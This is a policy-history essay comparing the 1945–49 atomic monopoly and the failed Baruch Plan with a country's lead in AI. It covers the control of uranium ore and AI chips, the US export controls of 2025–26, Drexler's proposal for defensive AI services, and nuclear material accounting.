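# Why an AI lead differs from a nuclear monopoly for building security regimes

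## The atomic monopoly, the Baruch Plan and the idea of using an AI lead

From July 1945 to August 1949, the period of the atomic monopoly, only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials offered during these years to place the technology under an international authority if every other country accepted the same control. The Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb, and an arms race followed.

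Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hope that a country or coalition ahead in AI could do better than the United States did with its atomic monopoly. A lead is the advantage of the most advanced developer or country over the next, in time or in capability. They hope it would give the leader a chance to build a security regime, which is a standing set of rules, inspections and enforcement that limits a danger among states. An atomic bomb cannot help detect whether another country is making bombs, and it cannot shield a city from one. Advanced AI might do some of the monitoring and defense itself. But private companies own most advanced AI, anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, and the know-how spreads fast.

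### An offer from the only atomic power

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, tested its first device in July 1945. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Scientists had started to worry about a postwar arms race well before that. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was close, as the first Soviet test came a little over four years after the American one.

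In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and that no adequate military defense against them existed. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, on condition that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this condition mattered because most members of the General Assembly sided with the United States, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

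Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for drafting Washington's plan. It passed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as their expert on the bomb. They started with the common idea of a treaty outlawing the bomb, enforced by inspectors, but gave it up within weeks. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

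Their main reason was that atomic energy has both civilian and military uses. Much of the work needed to build a power station is also needed to build a bomb, so a country with its own uranium plants would always be partway to a bomb. Inspectors would have to know as much as the operators they were watching. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need about 300 inspectors, and they would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also thought that mutual suspicion would give every government a motive to cheat.

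So Barnard and colleagues proposed ownership by an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and license nations to do safer work. It would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no head start over others with similar plants. The group accepted from the outset that the American monopoly could not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Acheson's committee estimated that revealing the facts needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. Neither group set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

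### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch, who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, rewrote parts of it. In his speech on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed an international Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities potentially dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it would not recognize violations if its knowledge fell behind.

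Baruch named five offenses that deserved swift and certain punishment: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb-grade material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its license. He wanted no country to be able to use a veto to protect a violator. He argued that the Security Council would have little time for debate, because a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own territory might need twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

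Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its full know-how only after the control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium lay. The United States could then have walked away having given up very little, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the plan asked it to show both before the game had started.

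Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that reversed Baruch's order. It would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, with all stocks destroyed within three months of its entry into force. Measures to ensure compliance would follow, and the veto would stay. The draft left penalties to each country's own laws. At the end of July, Gromyko said it was wrong to infer that he favored only national punishment, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. In the same meeting, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

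Much of the dispute was about the order of these steps, and neither side's proposal was safe for both. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to foreigners while American factories kept making bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union had a secret program, which it did.

The talks produced no agreement. That autumn a Soviet diplomat told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection. In November Stalin approved a new proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables between him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson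 Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Department of Energy history is therefore slightly too strong in saying that neither side showed the least inclination to change its stated position, though Stalin wanted the inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, where his veto applied.

On 31 December 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the proposals in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. By 1959 it had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

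### Why the monopoly bought no agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One of the structural causes was that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them exactly what to bomb, which Soviet leaders saw as a mortal risk.

American confidence in the monopoly also hurt the chances of an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need one or two decades to build a bomb. Baruch came to believe that the United States could insist on its own terms because "we've got it and they haven't". *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) describes both views. Officials who expected to keep the monopoly until the mid-1950s were in no hurry to bargain it away. The bomb also looked like the only counterweight to the Soviet army as American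 troops left Europe.

Stalin was in no hurry either, because he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he expected it to succeed. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb.

It is unclear whether either government meant what it offered. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet government was doing much the same while trying to learn about the American program. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. Oppenheimer also criticized his own side, describing the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales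 (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The evidence is thinner for Moscow than for Washington, because historians have had much less Soviet material to work with. Still, if neither government wanted a deal, the episode is a poor test of whether a well-designed bargain could have worked, and better evidence about whether a country that is ahead will want to make one.

The negotiations were also muddled. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that it hardly mattered. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which a UN veto could not prevent. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better staff work would have saved the plan. They can imagine success only in a very different world, with changes such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia,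 leaders far more frightened of an arms race, a successful American strike on the Soviet nuclear program, or rough equality between the two powers in both nuclear and conventional arms.

Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, called for threatening war. The United States did not attack, partly because the public was tired of fighting and partly because officials were confident in their lead. Another reason was that a monopoly on the bomb did not make the United States strong enough to dictate terms. A raid would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army overran Europe.

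Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find, which is a greater problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead. Later events are consistent with this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of Baruch's Authority, was founded in 1957, eight years after the monopoly ended, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. These rules were more modest than those proposed in 1946, and several of the countries that negotiated them had nuclear weapons.

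### What carries over to other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history for people thinking about the next powerful technology, especially AI. One encouraging finding is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and the political order is already in upheaval. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which would have placed a whole industry under international ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that such support is shallow. Some of it came from hard-headed people who would back control only if their country gave up nothing, and it fell as spy scandals broke and relations soured. Secrecy and domestic politics made the effort harder. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it.

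Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about generalizing from the Baruch Plan because it is a single case, and one large shock could have changed its course. They therefore put more weight on how officials reasoned at each point than on the final result. They also list ways in which AI differs from the bomb. Private firms develop most AI, it is already in commercial use around the world, the cost of entry is lower, and verification looks harder. A larger nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau of that kind.

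Advanced AI may also give no demonstration as persuasive as the bombing of Hiroshima before governments have to decide what to do about it. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian, asks in Summerscales's article whether AI has reached its own September 1945. By that September, people around the world had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

### Drexler's AI services

The most developed sketch of what a technically advanced world might do in place of a Baruch Plan comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, meaning AI systems built to perform defined tasks, rather than as a single general agent with its own long-term goals. Services include translating, designing an engine, searching a program for flaws and, in his account, developing new AI services. If machines take over that development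 work step by step, the whole collection can improve very quickly and eventually perform nearly every task far better than humans, without anybody having built a general agent.

His security argument depends on superhuman services coming before superhuman agents, so that people can use the services to prepare for the agents. Section 32 of the report describes this preparation in four steps.

The first is a design contest in which a red team of AI systems invents attacks and a blue team invents defenses. Where it is uncertain what a hypothetical weapon could do, Drexler would have the simulations favor the attackers. He would then give the defenders far greater resources, so that any defense that passes has a wide margin of safety. To be thorough, the contest would have to explore nearly everything that technology permits, at least on paper.

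The next step is early deployment, in which the defenses that survived are put in place before the threats exist, with more equipment and computing power than they strictly need. After that comes continuing physical surveillance, which is meant to set a reliable upper limit on what a possibly hostile actor could do with the machines and materials it has, without anyone having to guess its intentions. The last step is continuing protection, which consists of measures that stop a threat from maturing. Drexler concedes that crude measures would mean heavy intervention or tight limits on what people may own, but he thinks better designs could be milder.

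He wants these services to be "impartial" and "genuinely defensive" because present arrangements are neither. Nuclear deterrence protects one country by threatening another, so it contributes to the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on "unopposed preparation". Drexler does not define the phrase, but in context the opponents are superintelligent agents that nobody has built yet, so they cannot interfere with preparations against them. He then assumes that civilization as a whole could put enormous resources into the effort. That assumption fails if the opponent is an existing rival government. In 1946 the Soviet Union already had a bomb program, and it opposed American preparations from the first week. A state that watched another install worldwide surveillance and protective measures would have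 similar reasons to resist, whatever the other state said about impartiality.

Drexler knows that he has left this out. He sets aside what he calls "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people want and how they will act, and he describes the section as a sketch that raises more questions than it explores. The open questions include who would write and enforce the security policies, how a constitutional order could lock itself in while leaving room for different systems of law, how to get there from here, and whether powerful, cautious governments would see enough shared interest to take that path. He also observes that any attempt to take control of the world with a single AI agent would likely provoke preemptive opposition from powerful actors. A leading country that builds the defenses alone could provoke the same opposition.

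He also doesn't say that any country should build them alone. Elsewhere in the report, he expects AI research to stay spread across many groups, though he allows that fast progress with proprietary tools could put the leader far ahead of second place. The idea that whoever is ahead should build them goes beyond what he says, and it draws as much on the American position of 1946 as on his report.

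In Section 31, Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", abilities that are enormous by present standards, from the "superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has a superpower in a field such as hacking, strategic planning or technology development only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one actor can have each. Supercapabilities come with the technology, but dominance also requires that others lack the same abilities, which may never happen or may not last. By this standard the atomic bomb was always a supercapability, but it did not amount to dominance even during the monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

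### From a lead to a regime

Baruch told the commission that there was no adequate defense against the bomb, so his plan had to rely on controlling materials and punishing violators, both of which required Soviet consent. If AI could provide a real defense, the leader in AI would depend less on its rivals' consent. This is the main reason to think an AI lead might be worth more than the atomic one. The leader would still have to complete seven steps to turn its lead into a regime.

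1. Deny the input. The leader needs a choke point, an input so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny it to others. In 1946 the candidate was uranium. For AI it is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

2. Count it. Nuclear inspectors practice material accountancy: they measure the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in a plant, to find whether any is missing. Compute accounting would mean keeping track of AI chips and of how much computation they perform, and for what.

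3. Prove the lead. A rival will not pay for protection from an advantage that it does not believe in. Proof can also give the advantage away, as Acheson's committee feared when it put a figure on the cost of disclosure.

4. Keep it long enough. All the other work has to fit inside the lead, and there are two ways to measure that time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. Followers have shortcuts. They can steal a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which copies like any other file. They can download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may have. Or they can use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another in order to imitate it.

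5. Inspect. Safeguards are the measures by which inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the talks of 1946 stuck on how much such inspectors would see. Structured transparency is the hoped-for way out: arrangements that let an inspector learn an agreed fact and as little else as possible.

6. Defend. This is the task of defensive AI services, which detect, block or repair attacks, or check that others keep an agreement. A system that finds weaknesses in order to repair them can also find them for an attacker, so the security dilemma returns here.

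7. Entrench. Entrenchment means putting a defense or rule in place so that it still works after rivals have equal technology. In August 1949 the United States had a growing stockpile of bombs and the most experienced weapons scientists in the world, but no Authority, no inspectors and no treaty.

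## Controlling the scarce input: uranium ore and AI chips

Withholding an input prolongs a lead only if the lack of that input is what delays the follower. A country cannot build an atomic bomb until it has physicists, factories and uranium. If its factories will take five years to build, an embargo that makes it spend three years searching for ore gains the leader no time. The leader also has to judge how much of the input the follower needs and how much it could find elsewhere at any price. In 1945 American officials badly misjudged how much uranium the Soviet Union could find.

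### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

General Groves began trying to corner the supply of uranium while the Manhattan Project was still building its first bomb. His staff ran a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project. They searched tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy rights to the ore. The Manhattan Project sent the money through Groves's personal bank account to avoid questions from Congress. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* lists his deposits as $37.5 million by 1947, and the Trust's purchases from the Belgian Congo in 1944 alone as 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide.

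On 3 December 1945 Groves sent the Trust's conclusions to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). He estimated that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium from the countries then producing it. Of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine commercially, 60% were in South Africa, part of the British Empire, and 40% were in Sweden. Groves also considered the poor ores that a country might mine in ten years or more if it ignored cost. The Trust's group had 35% of these, in the United States and India, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65%.

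Groves called all these figures rough approximations. He assumed an atomic energy project needed a stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and he conceded that the Trust could never control the whole world supply. Those two statements should have worried his readers despite the 97% figure, because 100 tons was less than a tenth of what the Trust had bought from the Congo in one year. A rival could be shut out of nearly all the world's uranium and still have enough to start.

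The Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw the Trust, discussed the letter that month. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves wanted to mine the high-grade deposits as early as possible and hoped to exhaust those in the Congo within ten years. He asked the members to reaffirm a policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium wherever it lay. Patterson saw no alternative until the powers could reach a wider arrangement, and the committee agreed. The policy was in tension with the three governments' November declaration that no atomic monopoly could last.

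### Where the Soviet Union found its ore

Groves named Russia as the most likely challenger, but he thought its ores were far inferior and very probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The committee heard that mining the poor Soviet and Argentine deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique. Groves added that he had no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

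Stalin did disregard the cost, and he also had better ore outside Soviet borders. The Red Army occupied the old radium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* suggests that Soviet officials may have copied the terms from the Western allies' 1944 agreement with Belgium, which Soviet spies had reported. By 1948 the mines employed 7,966 people, including 3,563 German prisoners of war, and with prisoners to work the mines, the Soviet government did not face the costs that Groves had in mind.

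According to Zeman, nobody knew in August 1945 that the Saxon side of the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, held the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Groves mentioned neither Germany nor Czechoslovakia in his letter.

The Soviet Union also captured uranium in Germany. In 1945, Soviet scientists searching the occupied country found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, roughly the minimum stock in Groves's letter. One of them recalled that it saved the program about a year. Domestic production started very small. The government ordered its first uranium mine in November 1942, at Taboshar in Tajikistan, and *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015) puts the mine's output the following May in single-digit tonnes.

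*Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* (Bukharin 1996) estimates how much uranium each country had produced for the Soviet complex by the early 1990s. The figures cover more than four decades, so they are a better guide to where the ore was than to how fast it was mined in the 1940s.

| Source | Uranium (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 295,000 |
| East Germany | 220,000 |
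| Czechoslovakia (Czech lands) | 100,590 |
| Bulgaria | 25,000 |
| Hungary | 19,880 |

About 55% of the total came from Eastern Europe. The share was probably higher at the start, since the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says most of the first ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while Soviet engineers were still building roads and mines in Central Asia. By 1948 the Soviet program had enough ore for industrial-scale production, and nobody in the West had a good idea of how much it had.

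The embargo probably had some effect. Bukharin writes that a shortage of uranium remained a major constraint on the Soviet program until new mining centers opened in the 1960s and early 1970s. The shortage would surely have been less severe with access to Congolese and Canadian ore. But such a shortage limits the size of a country's arsenal for much longer than it delays the first bomb, which mattered most for the Baruch Plan.

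### Why chips are harder to replace than ore

An AI chip passes through several factories, and only a few companies can run each stage well. The Dutch firm ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto silicon. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses these machines to produce the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC does this for Nvidia, the leading designer. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea are the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic die quickly. Packaging then joins logic and memory on a common base with thousands of tiny wires.

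Chinese companies can perform every stage, but less well. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints a single layer in several passes with older ones, which is slower and costs more. According to the research group Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese memory is two generations behind the best. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese firms to build their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

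Poor ore makes uranium more expensive to produce but no worse once refined, whereas poor lithography makes a worse chip. The most powerful 2026 product from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the Ascend 950. It does arithmetic at roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

A shortage at one stage also leaves capacity at the others idle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Just 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but Huawei cannot use that many dies because it cannot get enough HBM.

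For several years Huawei got around these limits with foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that it stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC despite the controls. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before an American ban in December 2024. Much like the uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany, these stocks covered the years before domestic production could take over. Epoch AI expects the HBM to run out in 2026.

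### American export controls in December 2026

The current controls date from October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes their first aim as strangling the Chinese AI industry by denying it high-end chips. The officials who wrote the controls made mistakes that resemble Groves's. They underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and they relied on a limit on chip-to-chip connection speeds that manufacturers could easily evade. They also tried to hold Chinese foundries at the 14-to-16-nanometer generation of chips, but in September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this case the most dramatic demonstration of the problem.

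Washington has since tightened and loosened the rules. It extended them in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 140 companies and other entities to its trade blacklist. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce after protests from industry and allied governments. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. Chinese companies had to wait several months to order it and could then do so only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

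These rules barely restricted rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

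A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said it was meant to align the limits on remote access with those on shipping chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s would reach it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover any single site that could train one. The rule also counts data centers together if their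 operators run them as one system.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the customer is American-owned, because officials think chips sent to these countries are more likely to be diverted. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The stated penalty for not doing so is "future export restrictions", and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about existing arrangements contestable. The rule's effect depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sellers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, which shell companies can hide.

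The rule governs chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so it does not clearly reach a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such a broad new power. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that it defines cloud services too narrowly.

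### What China makes, smuggles and rents

Analysts compare different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same theoretical computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the estimate's range. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will have no HBM, which makes them slower at much of the work of running a model, and most of the other half will use up the stockpile of foreign HBM or rely on smuggled memory.

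*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached similar figures by assuming very high Chinese production. It projects Huawei's computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both estimates leave out other Chinese designers of AI chips, which compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, such as the $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware that American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The methods roughly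 agree, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Customs records also point to a large trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Rented computing power is the hardest to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. That is more than four times all the computing power inside China at the time, so renting even a modest share would add significantly to China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this power unless it makes cloud companies identify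 their customers. An agreement between states to count chips would have the same problem.

The best evidence that rented chips matter comes from the Chinese companies that use them. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If American developers kept to their schedule, Moonshot would be at least six months further behind by its next release. But this is a company's guess about a complete cutoff, and the new rule allows for licenses and smaller rentals. Another developer, Z.AI, has already missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule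 could push the release into 2027. It is hard to say how much of Z.AI's delay comes from the chip shortage and how much from the limits on distillation.

### How a chip embargo differs from an ore embargo

Uranium keeps indefinitely, and a country can use it twice. Bukharin explains that Soviet plants recovered about 99% of the uranium that had gone through their plutonium reactors, then enriched it for other weapons. Every ton a country obtained despite the Trust was a permanent gain. Chips, by contrast, wear out, and newer ones outperform them well before then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Based on figures in Epoch AI's smuggling report, China held roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total grew at the same pace as sales and China added nothing, China's share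 would fall below 4% after one year and to about 1.5% after two.

This makes leaks less serious for a chip embargo, although the leader has to maintain it year after year. The embargo also works slowly, because old chips keep working after better ones come out. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that developers have kept using earlier generations to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known AI chip clusters still relied mainly on the H100's generation.

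Commercial interests also made uranium easier to control than chips. The mining company that sold Congolese ore to the Trust profited from the arrangement, receiving a 15% premium on the American share of the price. Uranium had few other uses in 1945, so hardly anyone lost business when Groves secured the supply. Export controls, by contrast, require Nvidia to give up sales in one of the world's largest markets. Data centers, cloud companies and allied governments also lose something when Washington restricts chips, and their objections helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule. The H200 decision shows that a president may also value the sales more than denying China the chips, or withhold them as leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy gives China more high-end chips for building leading models than it would otherwise have.

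Critics of the controls argue that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and sales figures partly support this. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. More customers also help Huawei improve its software. That software is still so far behind Nvidia's that Huawei's engineers could not help the developer DeepSeek complete a training run on Ascend chips. But the controls are only part of the reason China is building its own industry. When Washington lifted its limits on one Nvidia chip in July 2025, Beijing imposed its own restrictions because it wanted a domestic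 industry regardless of US controls.

The chip embargo looks much stronger than the Trust in one respect, because placing more orders does not produce more memory or better lithography machines. Groves wrongly assumed that cost would limit what a rival did, so the embargo should be tested against a China that ignores cost. Epoch AI considers two such cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Both forecasts depend on Chinese engineers not building an advanced lithography machine before 2030. The committee made the same kind of judgment in 1945, when it believed that Soviet ore would need a revolution in extraction technique. The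 judgment about lithography rests on better evidence, since Chinese firms have already spent years and a great deal of money trying to build such a machine.

How much such a gap in chips helps the leader depends on what the leader is trying to prevent. If the aim is to avoid being overtaken, a rival with a twentieth of the chips is at a serious disadvantage every year. If the aim is to keep the rival from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the rival has to reach that level only once, and a shortage of chips may only delay this. Similarly, the Soviet Union could build a bomb with far less uranium than the United States had, because a bomb program needs a fixed amount.

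## Keeping count: fissile material and computing power

Nuclear inspectors organize their work around that fixed amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls it a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

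There is no known amount of computation that makes an AI model dangerous, comparable to the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb, so proposals to limit AI training choose a number of arithmetic operations as a warning threshold. The accounting problem is still similar. In both cases, a government declares what it has, inspectors check what they can, and the amount left unexplained has to be smaller than the amount that would break the agreement.

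### Measuring plutonium

Inspectors have to find a loss before the thief can turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

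At a power reactor the fuel comes in separate assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and none should be missing. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, are much harder to check because the plutonium moves through them as liquid and powder. The operator has to measure it, and then calculates for each part of the plant, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

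Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg. That is enough for a bomb, but it's possible that no plutonium is missing, because each of the four figures has some error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance, 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 25% in a waste store.

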